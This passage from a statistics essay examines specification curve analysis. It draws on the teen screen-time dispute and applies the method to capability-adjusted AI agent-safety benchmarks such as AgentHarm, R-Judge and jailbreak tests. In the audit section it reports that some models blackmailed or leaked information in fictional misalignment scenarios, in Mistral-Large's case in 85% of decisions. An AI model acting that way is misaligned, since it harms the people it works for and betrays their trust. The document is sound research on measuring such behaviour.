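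The direct effect is also harder to estimate, because something unmeasured may influence both final capability and safety. For example, suppose two untreated models have capabilities of 50 and 60 and safety scores of 60 and 65, and the second is better on both because its developer had cleaner training data. Two treated models have the same difference in data and the same safety scores, but the method has lowered their capabilities by 10 points, to 40 and 50. The method has no effect on safety, and the raw difference is correctly zero. But the slope within each group is 0.5 and the groups are 10 points apart in capability, so the adjusted difference is 0 − 0.5 × (−10) = +5. This happens because, at a capability of 50, the analyst is comparing a treated model that had cleaner data with an untreated one that did not.

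Cinelli and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the relation reverses. One plausible reason is that when a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, something else must have caused it, such as malnutrition, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking.

**A test that counts failure as safety.** AgentHarm is a test of this kind. If a model refuses some of the harmful tasks and attempts the rest,

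safety score = 1 − (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it tries

A weak model that never refuses and succeeds 30% of the time scores 70%, while a strong model that refuses half the tasks and succeeds at 80% of the rest scores 60%.

Adjusting for capability is of limited help here because the formula multiplies the two rates. Raising the refusal rate from zero to 50% adds 15 points to the weak model's score but would add 40 points to the score of a model with an 80% success rate, so no single adjusted difference describes both. The adjustment would also need a measure of success at tasks like those in the test, which a knowledge benchmark such as MMLU does not provide.

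Suppose a safety method leaves refusals at zero but lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. The safety score rises from 20% to 40% because the model completes fewer harmful tasks. If the analysis holds success fixed, the method's effect is zero, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether the model refuses more. It is cleaner to report refusals and completed harmful tasks as separate outcomes, each with its own curve.

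### The dispute over teenagers and screens

The best documented dispute over which specifications belong together concerns technology use and adolescent well-being. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a specification curve analysis on three large surveys with 355,358 participants. They found a negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which they considered too small to justify a change in policy. The median standardised coefficients were between −0.01 and −0.04. (At −0.04, a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average would have well-being 0.04 standard deviations below average.) The study became famous for its comparison with eating potatoes, which had an association with well-being of similar size.

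In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues re-ran the analysis on the same surveys and reproduced the original results with the original settings. After they made four changes, the median coefficients for social media use among girls ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, larger than those for binge drinking or hard drug use. Treated as simple correlations, a coefficient of −0.04 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation in well-being, and −0.24 to about 6%.

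| Change in the 2022 analysis | Kind of decision |
|---|---|
| Examine social media and other activities separately, instead of all screen time including television | A different exposure, so a different question |
| Examine girls and boys separately | A different population, so a different question |
| Leave possible mediators out of the covariates | Depends on what causes what |
| Give each well-being scale equal weight | Measurement |

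The first two changes do not show that the original result was wrong, because a weak average association across all teenagers and all screens is compatible with a stronger one for girls on social media. But a parent or a minister worried about social media would learn little from the average, and the huge number of specifications behind it could make it seem to settle the narrower question too.

Choosing the covariates is a Type U decision. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020) objects that several studies controlled for physical activity or attitudes toward school, which may be among the ways technology does harm. If screens displace exercise and lack of exercise lowers mood, controlling for exercise removes part of the effect. But teenagers who dislike sport may already be inclined to spend more time on their phones, in which case exercise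 is a confounder and the analysis should control for it. One survey at one point in time can hardly separate these explanations, so it would be fairer to show the results both with and without the control.

The critics have a strong case on measurement. Del Giudice and Gangestad point out that Orben and Przybylski used more than 15,000 shortened measures of well-being, each made from one or more questions. One of the full questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability (share of signal) of about 0.80, while a single item from it has an estimated reliability of about 0.14. Random error shrinks a correlation in proportion to the square root of reliability, so a single item would show an association only about 42% as large as the full scale would, and four items about 70%. The shortened measures made the multiverse look thorough but pulled its median towards zero.

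Functional form was also in dispute. In their commentary *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) object to the reliance on linear correlations in a related study by Orben and Przybylski. They report twice as many depressed teenagers among heavy users of social media as among light users, with a clearer relation for girls. Many studies also find that teenagers who use no digital media are slightly worse off than those who use about an hour a day. A straight line fitted to this pattern understates the decline in well-being among heavier users.

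Orben and Przybylski also had evidence for their position. In an earlier reply to critics, they repeated the analysis on the British survey with some changes, including adding a measure of self-harm that the critics had requested. The median coefficient moved only from −0.032 to −0.051. It was −0.069 for girls and −0.037 for boys, compared with −0.061 for wearing glasses. The result therefore held under some of the proposed changes, and the largest coefficients in the 2022 analysis came from narrowing the question to social media and girls. Twenge and colleagues had already singled out that combination in 2020, so they did not make the choice blind. Testing it on a new data set would be fairer.

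None of these coefficients measures how much harm social media causes. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) followed the same adolescents over time and found that the relation ran in both directions. They describe the effects as small at best, different for girls and boys, and dependent on the method of analysis. The two camps therefore agree that sex and analytic choices matter, but disagree about the size of the association that should guide policy.

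### Pruning 2,016 specifications

An analyst adjusting a safety finding for capability could easily repeat the mistakes in this dispute. Suppose the analyst has six capability indexes: MMLU, GPQA, a principal component computed from twelve benchmarks including those two, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the LMArena rating and agentic task success. Each can be included in the regression or left out, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 non-empty sets of covariates. With eight panels and four functional forms, there are 63 × 8 × 4 = 2,016 specifications.

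The analyst has to define the estimand before pruning specifications. Here it is the average difference in refusal score, at equal general capability, between chat models with and without a safety method, among all chat models available in a given year.

MMLU and GPQA can merge into the larger composite. A supplement by Del Giudice and Gangestad gives a formula for the reliability of a composite. For k equally good tests that share nothing but the ability, it reduces to

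reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one test. If r is 0.6, two tests reach 0.75 and twelve reach 0.95. Real benchmarks share other influences, so the gain will be smaller, but a twelve-test composite should still be a better covariate than either test alone. The principal component and the ECI are close enough in purpose and breadth to count as equivalent if they rank the models similarly. Using both in one regression would add little.

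LMArena's voters may penalise refusals, which would make the rating an effect of the outcome, so it is best to drop the rating. Each index appears in 32 of the 63 index sets, so keeping the rating would affect 1,024 of the 2,016 specifications. That is enough to shift the median, even if nobody chose specifications to favour a result. An analyst who doubts that voters penalise refusals could treat the choice as uncertain and run a separate curve that includes the rating.

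Agentic task success needs different treatment because it may be a mediator. A method that makes agents more cautious may also make them complete fewer ordinary tasks. Task success can go into a separate curve for the direct effect, alongside one of the two composites. The composites could also be mediators if safety training changes them noticeably. Comparing chat models with their base models, where scores for both exist, would show how large that change is.

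The panels and functional forms need the same scrutiny:

| Decision | Keep in the main curve | Move to a separate curve | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates (63 sets) | Principal component alone; ECI alone | Either composite together with agentic task success | The other 59 sets |
| Panels (8) | Chat models with at least 75% valid answers; the same with at least 90% | Newest model per family; largest model per family; open-weight models only; models at their highest reasoning setting | Base models; all chat models except the two with the lowest safety scores |
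| Functional forms (4) | Straight line; logit converted to points; capability as ranks | Partial rank correlation | None |

The main curve now has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 specifications. The direct-effect curve also has 12, as does the model-family curve, which uses either the newest or the largest model from each family. The curves for open-weight models and for the highest reasoning setting have six each. The partial rank correlations have no points to plot, so they get a separate display of four specifications. This leaves 52 specifications in total and removes the other 1,964.

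Some of these decisions depend on the data. The straight line and the logit are interchangeable when most safety scores lie between 30% and 70%, but the straight line should be dropped when many scores are near 100%. The two thresholds for valid answers should both be included only if they leave panels of similar size, because otherwise one estimate will be much less precise than the other.

Checks of this kind can use the number of models, the spread of the scores and the correlations between capability indexes, but they should not use the estimates themselves. Merging indexes because they gave similar adjusted differences, or dropping one because its result looked odd, would be another way of selecting results. Del Giudice and Gangestad accept checks on the quality of a measure after data collection if the checks ignore its relation to the outcome, though they would prefer the checks to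 be pre-registered.

Twelve specifications are far fewer than 2,016, but Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that a small set of comparable analyses supports better conclusions than a large set of mismatched ones. They expect readers to distrust a small multiverse and advise against it. However, the small set depends more heavily on the causal diagram. If safety training changes general capability more than the analyst assumed, all twelve estimates share the same error, and their close agreement would not reveal it.

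## Can the whole curve be tested when models are few and related?

Suppose all twelve specifications in the pruned curve favour the safety method. They reuse the same models, so they might well agree even if the method did nothing. Shuffling the names showed how much agreement to expect by chance for the hurricanes and the job applications. That test doesn't carry over directly to safety methods, because developers choose which models to train with a method, and models from one developer resemble each other.

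Simonsohn and colleagues say the shuffle assumes only exchangeability. For a safety method, this would mean that every model in the panel was equally likely to receive the method, which is false if developers try it first on their strongest models.

Shuffling the treatment labels also breaks the link between treatment and capability. With index A in the six-model example, group membership accounts for 60% of the variance in capability. In a large panel with the same imbalance, the standard error of the adjusted difference is about 1.6 times as large as with balanced groups (1/√(1 − 0.6)). Shuffled groups are nearly balanced, so their estimates vary too little. Comparing a single adjusted estimate with them would give a false alarm about 21% of the time instead of 5%. Summaries based on z-scores are less affected, because each standard error already reflects the imbalance.

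### Models that share their errors

Models from one developer often share training data, methods and a common ancestor, so their safety scores may depart from the expected level in the same direction. Suppose that eight developers have three models each, that each developer applies the treatment to all of its models or none, and that the departures have a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer. Leaving capability aside, the variance of a group's mean is then 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times what it would be for independent models. The 24 models therefore provide as much information as 12 independent ones, and a test that ignores the correlation gives a false positive about 17% of the time. Adding more models from the same eight developers could never raise the equivalent number of independent models above 16.

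Models from different developers may not be independent either. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, mostly on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model errs and how often other models choose each wrong answer. On the corrected scale, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means the maximum possible agreement.

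They also measured how much the models' writing differed by compressing their answers to separate, open-ended prompts. The average corrected agreement was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou also cite earlier findings that models from different leading developers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected.

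The study is only indirect evidence about safety scores, because none of its ten benchmarks tests refusals or resistance to attacks, and sharing particular wrong answers is different from having similar total scores after adjustment for capability. Still, it makes independence a poor default assumption. Because pairs that share a model are related, the researchers resampled the 38 models instead of the 703 pairs. This accounts for some of the dependence, but they did not group the models by developer, so their intervals could still be too narrow if models from the same developer behave alike.

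### Building curves without an effect

Analysts can replace the simple shuffle with other ways of producing data in which the method has no effect. One is to shuffle what is left of the safety scores after adjusting for capability:

1. Fit a regression of safety on capability, leaving treatment out. Keep each model's predicted score and its residual.
2. Shuffle the residuals among the models, and add each one to the predicted score of the model that receives it.
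3. Run the full regression, including treatment, on these artificial scores.
4. Use the same shuffle in every specification, summarise the curve, and repeat many times.

Each model keeps its own capability and treatment, so the artificial curves have the same imbalance as the real one. The procedure assumes that the capability relation has the right shape and that the residuals are interchangeable. A ceiling on the safety test violates the second assumption, because models near 100% have small residuals and shuffling gives them large ones. Similarity between models in the same family violates it too. The shuffle is also harder to carry out when specifications use different panels, because a residual can move to a model that another specification leaves out.

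The bootstrap avoids that difficulty by drawing models instead of moving residuals. The statistical package specr implements it for specification curves, and specr's *Inference with specification curve analysis* explains the procedure. Applied to a safety method, it works as follows:

1. In each specification, subtract the estimated effect from the treated models' safety scores, so that the adjusted difference becomes exactly zero.
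2. Draw as many models as the panel contains, at random and with replacement, and use the same draw for every specification.
3. Refit every specification to the drawn models and summarise the curve.
4. Repeat, say, 1,000 times, and count how often the summary is at least as extreme as the real one.

This procedure doesn't need random assignment, but it needs independent models, and enough of them to represent the population. Drawing six times with replacement from six models gives only about four different models on average, and the regression has to estimate an intercept, a slope and a treatment effect from those. The software also requires regressions that are linear in the outcome, so it would reject a logistic regression on counts of safe responses. Mistakes in this kind of code are easy to miss. For example, an early development version of the package refitted each specification to too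 many rows, which made the p-values too small.

The bootstrap fails badly on the six invented models, where the adjusted differences range from −2 to +10. Once those effects are subtracted, every model lies exactly on a line, so every bootstrap estimate that can be computed is zero. The median before subtraction is +4, so 1,000 draws give a p-value of 0.001. The bootstrap, like a standard error, measures only the scatter within each specification, so the result looks decisive even though the three indexes disagree about the direction of the effect.

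When the models are related, the analyst can draw whole developers instead of individual models. The steps are the same, except that each draw includes all of a developer's models, and a developer drawn twice counts as two. This method allows a developer's models to be as similar as they like to one another, but it assumes that developers are independent. That assumption fails if several companies build on the same open-weight model or train on each other's outputs. The method also needs many developers, because eight draws from eight developers include only about five different ones on average.

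### The smallest possible p-value

If a lottery had decided which models received the method, the shuffle would be exact, but its one-sided p-value could not fall below 0.05 with these six models. There are 20 ways to choose three treated models out of six, and the real labeling is one of them, so even if it gives the largest estimate, the p-value is 1/20. With index A, the real labeling does give the largest estimate, +4, and the next highest is +2.7, so the p-value is 0.05.

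If each developer treats all of its models or none, treatment labels have to be shuffled between developers rather than between individual models. With eight developers, four of them treated, there are 70 possible labelings, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, however many models each developer has released.

| What is labeled | Treated | Possible labelings | Lowest one-sided p-value |
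|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 developers | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 8 developers | 2 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 8 developers | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |

The situation in the last row is probably common, since a new method often starts at one company. A shuffle would then need at least 20 developers to reach a p-value of 0.05. Going from 12 specifications to 2,016 wouldn't lower that minimum, because every specification uses the same labelings.

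An analyst can make the shuffle fairer by exchanging labels only between models of equal capability, so that the models labeled as treated are always as capable as the ones actually treated. But this allows fewer labelings, which can raise the lowest possible p-value. With index A, only two models have the same capability, so there are two possible labelings and the p-value cannot be lower than 0.5.

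More labelings are possible when developers have both treated and untreated models. If four developers each treated two of their four models, shuffling within developers would allow 6⁴ = 1,296. But the treated models are usually the newer ones, so any other improvement between releases would look like an effect of the method.

Shuffling residuals can give a p-value below the limit, but only under stronger assumptions. Six residuals have 720 possible orders, and with index A the real order gives the highest estimate, so the p-value is 1/720, or 0.0014. This result assumes that the line is right and that the six residuals are interchangeable, and six models are far too few to check either assumption.

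### What the share and the spread mean

The curve alone can't replace a joint test. The share of specifications that are significant depends on which ones are on the list, and adding near-copies of a significant specification raises the share without adding any evidence. A share of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the finding is 80% likely to be true.

The overlap between specifications can also produce a high share of significant estimates by chance. In a bootstrap that assumed no effect, using specr's example data with 1,000 rows and 24 specifications, the middle 95% of curves had from 0 to 10 significant positive estimates, so a share of 40% would not have been unusual.

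The spread of the curve is not a confidence interval either. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples if its assumptions held. The curve's range has no such property. It can only stay the same or widen as the analyst adds specifications, and more data need not narrow it.

A narrow curve can also hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose twelve specifications give estimates between 5 and 6 points, each with a standard error of 4. With six models and three coefficients to estimate, the usual 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, instead of the 1.96 for large samples. An estimate of 5.5 has an interval from about −7 to +18.

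### Choosing a specification after seeing the results

A significant joint test doesn't show which specifications have an effect. *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi et al., 2024) provides a correction that lets a researcher choose a specification after seeing all the results and still control the rate of false alarms.

PIMA splits each specification's estimate into contributions from each observation, here a model. A model's contribution is its treatment label multiplied by its safety score, after removing the part of each that capability predicts. If the method has no effect, positive and negative contributions should roughly cancel. PIMA then flips the signs of the contributions at random, using the same flips in every specification, and recalculates the standardised totals. Repeating this shows how large the totals become by chance.

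The analyst can correct the p-value of one specification by comparing its total with the largest total anywhere on the curve after each set of flips. Suppose the specification has a standardised total of 2.5. If the largest total on the curve exceeds 2.5 in 8% of the sets of flips, the corrected p-value is 0.08, even if the ordinary one was 0.01. The same approach gives a p-value for the whole curve and a lower bound on the number of specifications with a non-zero effect.

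The original version assumes independent observations. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends it to clustered observations, such as repeated interviews with the same person or, in principle, models from the same developer. PIMAX fits a separate regression within each cluster, reduces each cluster's result to one number, then flips signs for whole clusters.

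In an example, Vesely and Andreella analysed disability among 5,325 older Italians, using 48 specifications. Before correction, financial stress was significant in half of the specifications, chronic illness in a third, and the interaction between sex and age in all 48. After correction, none of the three was significant in any specification. The correction covered 408 tests of several predictors, so it was stricter than a correction for a single effect would be. Even so, the example shows that an effect that is significant in every specification may not remain so after correcting for the number of specifications tested.

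For AI models, the main obstacle is the small size of the panel. The guarantee holds only as the number of clusters grows, and the simulations used 20 to 40 clusters with 10 or 20 observations each. Wang and colleagues' panel had seven developers with at least three models each. A regression on one developer's three models would be very unstable.

The proof also does not cover cases where a few clusters dominate the result. In the six-model example with index A, the contributions are 0.04, 0.16, 1, 1, 0.16 and 0.04, so the two models with a capability of 30 account for 83% of the total. The contributions are worth inspecting even without a test, because they show which models the adjusted difference depends on.

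PIMA also requires the analyst to fix the set of specifications and the test settings in advance. It cannot repair a bad specification. If a specification omits a confounder, PIMA may correctly detect a non-zero association that the safety method did not cause.

### Averaging the specifications

Bayesian model averaging, where the "models" are regressions, combines the estimates into one, giving more weight to specifications that the data support. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (Semken and Rossell, 2022) proposes it to replace the median-based joint test, which weights every set of covariates equally.

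Their objection is easiest to see with one necessary covariate. Suppose a method has no effect, but omitting capability creates a false difference of 6 points. The specification that includes capability gives about 0, the one that omits it gives about 6, and the median is about 3. As the panel grows, the estimates become more precise but the median stays near 3, so the test eventually always reports an effect. In a simple simulation, Semken and Rossell found a false-positive rate of 100%. Removing the worse specification before the analysis, as in the previous section, would also prevent this error, but only if the analyst knows which one is worse.

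Averaging uses the data to make that decision. A common approximation gives each specification a weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2). BIC is a score that falls as fit improves and rises with extra coefficients. If a specification with an estimate of +4 has a BIC 2 points lower than one with an estimate of +10, the weights are 73% and 27%, and the average is +5.6. Semken and Rossell use a stricter variant of this score to limit false positives. In the survey data behind the dispute over teenagers and screens, they found that associations differed by device, by sex and by whether teenagers or their parents assessed well-being, differences that the overall median had hidden.

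An average across specifications has a clear meaning only if the coefficient means the same thing in each one, so the direct and total effects of safety training cannot be averaged together. Averaging with BIC scores also requires the specifications to predict the same outcome for the same models, because the scores are not directly comparable otherwise. This rules out using them to average across panels, or across results in points and logits.

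Weighting by fit can also favour a bad control, such as a benchmark that marks refusals as errors. Averaging works best when the analyst has already removed such controls and has enough data to judge the rest.

### Reporting a small panel

If only one developer uses the method, or no untreated models are as capable as the treated ones, it is better to report no joint test and explain why. The curve can still show how much the estimate depends on the capability index, the panel and the functional form. Refitting the curve with one developer left out at a time would show whether the result depends on any one developer.

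Each specification should also have its own interval that accounts for the grouping of models by developer. With eight developers and treatment decided by developer, the analyst can simply average each developer's models and run the regression on the eight averages. That leaves five degrees of freedom after estimating three coefficients, so a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way. The analyst should state that the slope then describes differences between developers.

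A joint test is more reasonable when several developers use the method, several do not, and the two groups overlap in capability. Shuffling the method labels between developers could then serve as a rough check, reported with the number of possible labelings and the lowest p-value they allow. If three of seven developers use the method, there are 35 possible labelings, so a p-value of 0.03 would mean only that the real labeling ranked first. It would still depend on the doubtful assumption that any three of the seven could have adopted the method.

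## How much did one audit's capability-adjusted results change with the analysis?

In their July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues adjusted several safety results for capability and reported many of them more than once, with different metrics, panels or graders. They did not run a full specification curve, and the whole audit is exploratory. They wrote down hypotheses and thresholds before running each analysis, but those plans have no independent time stamp. Sorting the published estimates by size still gives an informal curve that shows how these choices moved the results.

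The audit follows up on a disagreement between benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four benchmarks rank 12 models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Identical rankings would give 1, and four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. Grok 4.20, for example, was the least safe model on AgentHarm and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues did not adjust for capability, so Wang and colleagues set out to do that.

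### Four benchmarks and three outcomes

The audit covers up to 22 models, but not every model has a score on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Models |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels 571 records of agent behavior as safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Handles 300 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks, based on 44 behaviors in eight categories | 19 |
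| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated office chat that contains planted instructions (100 cases) | 5 |

Five models are too few to say much about AgentDojo, so the comparisons rest mainly on the other three.

The capability covariate is the average of two standardized scores, from 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions. Wang and colleagues first used developers' published scores, but the MMLU scores failed a check of whether they measured the same thing as the rest of the data. They then ran both tests themselves under one protocol. The correlations changed somewhat, but none of the results for capability or the outside outcomes changed sign.

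The audit included three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks predict behavior that a capability test does not already predict. Task success is the share of 40 retail customer-service tasks that a model completes. Misalignment safety is the share of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios in which the model avoids blackmail and leaking information. Jailbreak safety measures how little harmful help the model gives on 50 forbidden prompts, each tried with three published jailbreak templates.

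Capability alone had a rank correlation of +0.60 with task success. After adjustment for capability, none of the safety scores was clearly related to task success, and the largest partial rank correlation was 0.23 in absolute value. Results for the two safety outcomes varied more.

### R-Judge and misalignment safety

Do models that judge other agents' behavior well also behave better themselves? The answer depends first on what counts as judging well. Specificity is the share of safe records that a model labels safe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it labels unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines recall with precision, which is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct:

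F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 has a serious flaw here, because a model that labels every record unsafe would outscore five of the 21 models, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Such a model has a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7%, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Wang and colleagues used specificity in their main analysis and recomputed the results with the other metrics.

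These are the partial rank correlations between R-Judge and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability:

| Estimate | R-Judge metric | Models | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.46 | Recall | 18 | |
| −0.29 | F1 | 18 | |
| +0.04 | Balanced accuracy | 20 | |
| +0.19 | Balanced accuracy | 18 | |
| +0.23 | Specificity | 25 | |
| +0.37 | Specificity | 20 | |
| +0.41 | Specificity | 18 | |
| +0.49 | Specificity | 18 | Residuals correlated directly, without ranking them again |

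The curve runs from −0.46 to +0.49 mostly because the estimates use different metrics, which measure different things. If a model becomes more likely to call records unsafe, its recall rises and its specificity falls, even if it is no better at telling safe and unsafe records apart. The positive estimates for specificity and the negative one for recall may therefore reflect the same pattern, in which models that are less likely to call a record unsafe tend to avoid blackmail and leaking. Balanced accuracy, which averages recall and specificity, gives estimates close to zero. Specificity alone can't show that models with better risk awareness behave more safely, so reporting only the +0.41 as evidence for that claim would greatly overstate the finding.

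The estimates for specificity alone all address the same basic question, and all are positive. The panel of 18 includes only models that also have an AgentHarm score, but that requirement has no bearing on the relation between R-Judge and misalignment. The panel of 20 drops it and is therefore the better choice. Using the panel of 20 barely changes the estimate for specificity but lowers the estimate for balanced accuracy from +0.19 to +0.04.

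The panel of 25 adds five newer models. Wang and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.30 for this extension and stopped pursuing it when the estimate was +0.23. They describe this as a fall from +0.41, but part of that fall comes from switching panels. Adding the new models to the 20-model panel lowered the correlation by 0.14, from +0.37. The +0.23 estimate also applies to a wider range of models than the others do.

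The last row of the table comes from a technical choice that most readers would never notice, which is whether to rank the residuals again before correlating them. Skipping the second ranking raises the R-Judge estimate from +0.41 to +0.49 and lowers the InjecAgent estimate from +0.47 to +0.41. This makes R-Judge, rather than InjecAgent, seem to be the better predictor of misalignment safety.

This matters largely because the estimates are imprecise. If the 18 models were independent, a rough 95% interval around +0.41 would run from −0.1 to +0.75. Wang and colleagues estimate that a panel of this size has about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and that about 40 models would raise the chance to 80%.

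They had also set 0.40 as the size at which a partial correlation would count as notable. With 18 models and no real relation, a correlation at least that large in either direction occurs about one time in ten. The audit has nine such correlations (three safety scores, each paired with three outcomes), so we should expect about one of them to reach 0.40 by chance. They had predicted in advance that AgentHarm would be the benchmark related to misalignment safety, but its estimate was only +0.16.

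### Capability and misalignment safety

The audit also reports how capability itself relates to misalignment safety. These are ordinary rank correlations with nothing adjusted away, except that the average within developers compares models only with others from the same company:

| Correlation | Models |
|---|---|
| −0.44 | The original 21 |
| −0.16 | 40 models, old and new |
| −0.14 | Average within six developers (30 models) |
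| +0.01 | 13 new models from the second round |
| +0.07 | All 19 new models |
| +0.54 | Six new models from the first round |

In the original panel, more capable models tended to be less safe in these scenarios. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, although o3-mini was a clear exception, at 1%. Even the statistical significance of this original correlation depended on the method. The usual formula gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, but the 95% interval from resampling the models runs from −0.85 to +0.09, which includes zero.

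Wang and colleagues added the new models in two rounds. They expected the negative correlation to persist or strengthen, but the correlation across the first six models was +0.54. Two days after fixing the first plan, they wrote a second one for 17 more candidates. They predicted that the combined panel's correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, as predicted, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22 and so included −0.44.

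The combined panel is also not a fresh test of the new prediction, because it includes the six models that prompted it. The 13 models from the second round, which are fresher evidence, show a correlation of almost exactly zero. With so few models, though, a rough interval extends more than 0.5 in each direction, so this result is also compatible with −0.44.

The difference between −0.44 and +0.07 does not establish that the relation has disappeared in newer models. Wang and colleagues estimated the change from the original panel to the combined one at +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. That interval is consistent with no change and with a change large enough to reverse the relation.

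A different mix of developers does not seem to explain the weaker estimate. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the combined panel, matching the original number from each developer, the median correlation was −0.17. A difference between generations of models could explain the weaker estimate, but so could chance.

The average within developers answers a different question, and the figure of −0.14 hides a wide spread:

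| Developer | Models | Correlation with misalignment safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |

The wide spread could partly be due to chance. Four models can come in only 24 orders, so a perfect reversal like Mistral's would happen by chance one time in 24. Anthropic's models all score close to the maximum, so their order depends on small differences. Wang and colleagues' average weights each developer by its number of models, which gives OpenAI more influence. Weighting all six equally changes the average from −0.14 to −0.27.

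Across the 20 models in the original panel with both scores, capability correlated at −0.41 with misalignment safety and +0.60 with task success, a difference of about −1. This result seemed stable, since the difference stayed between −0.90 and −1.16 when any one developer was left out. But leaving models out only tests whether the result depends on a few models in the existing panel, and adding new ones could still change it. Wang and colleagues did not measure task success for the new models, so the size of the difference in the combined panel is unknown.

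### AgentHarm and jailbreak safety

The steadiest of the audit's adjusted safety results is that models with higher AgentHarm scores also tend to resist jailbreaks better. The published estimates, again adjusted for capability, are all positive:

| Estimate | Analysis |
|---|---|
| +0.44 | One of the three templates, scored as part of the set |
| +0.50 | The same template, in an earlier single-template outcome |
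| +0.62 | Another of the three templates alone |
| +0.67 | Refusal rate from another grader in place of the AgentHarm score |
| +0.70 | The remaining template alone |
| +0.72 | Main analysis, average of three templates |
| +0.74 | The 18-model panel, with residuals correlated directly |
| +0.75 | The 18-model panel |

The two lowest estimates involve the template on which half of the models tied at the maximum. The two technical choices that mattered for R-Judge, the panel and the treatment of residuals, hardly matter here.

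The estimate with another grader is less informative than it looks because both the grader and the measure changed. A Gemini model read the saved AgentHarm answers and recorded how often each model refused. The official AgentHarm score doesn't count refusals as such, and the two measures correlate at only 0.69 across the 19 models. The +0.67 therefore reflects a slightly different relationship, between refusing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks. For the jailbreak outcome, Wang and colleagues changed only the grader, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

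The main estimate of +0.72 is still quite uncertain. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers, the 95% interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97. They also repeated the calculation under different assumptions about missing data, and under one of them the interval crossed zero.

Three of the 22 models have no AgentHarm score, because they produced malformed tool calls or the service used to reach them did not support the test. AgentHarm counts failure as safety, so a model that cannot form a valid tool call would probably look safe on it, however it responded to a jailbreak. In a panel this small, two or three such models could weaken the correlation considerably.

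Even if the correlation is as strong as it looks, it may not reveal much about safety in general. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the tests and asked them to sort the tests into categories. All seven placed both under blocking harm. Agreement between two tests of the same behavior suggests that both measure it reasonably well, but it does not show that a high AgentHarm score predicts other kinds of safe behavior. On the same 19 models, AgentHarm's partial correlation with misalignment safety was only +0.13.

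It is also uncertain whether AgentHarm predicts jailbreak safety better than misalignment safety. The difference between the two correlations is 0.59, with a p-value of 0.027 assuming the models are independent and 0.051 when the analyst resamples developers. Only the first result is significant at the 0.05 level.

Both tests also use OpenAI models to grade answers. Desai and colleagues examined whether pairs of benchmarks agree because they measure the same concept or because they use the same format. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a language-model grader strongly predicted agreement (coefficient 0.53). After they accounted for this, sharing a concept predicted no additional agreement (−0.06). Some of the +0.72 could therefore come from the shared grading method, and adjusting for MMLU and GPQA would not remove that part.

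There is weak evidence against the simpler explanation that some models do well on both tests because they refuse almost everything. Wang and colleagues gave the models harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counted the refusals. After adjustment for capability, the refusal rate on these prompts had a correlation of −0.01 with AgentHarm safety across 17 models.

### A trade-off that disappeared

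Early in the project, Wang and colleagues had seven models with scores on both R-Judge and AgentHarm. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, so models that were better at avoiding harmful tasks seemed to be worse at recognising harmless behavior. This would make sense if some models are more suspicious than others. Once they had 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

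To see how easily this could happen, they drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is close to the rate of about 27% that theory predicts for seven models with unrelated scores. A correlation at least as strong as the original 0.64 would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight.

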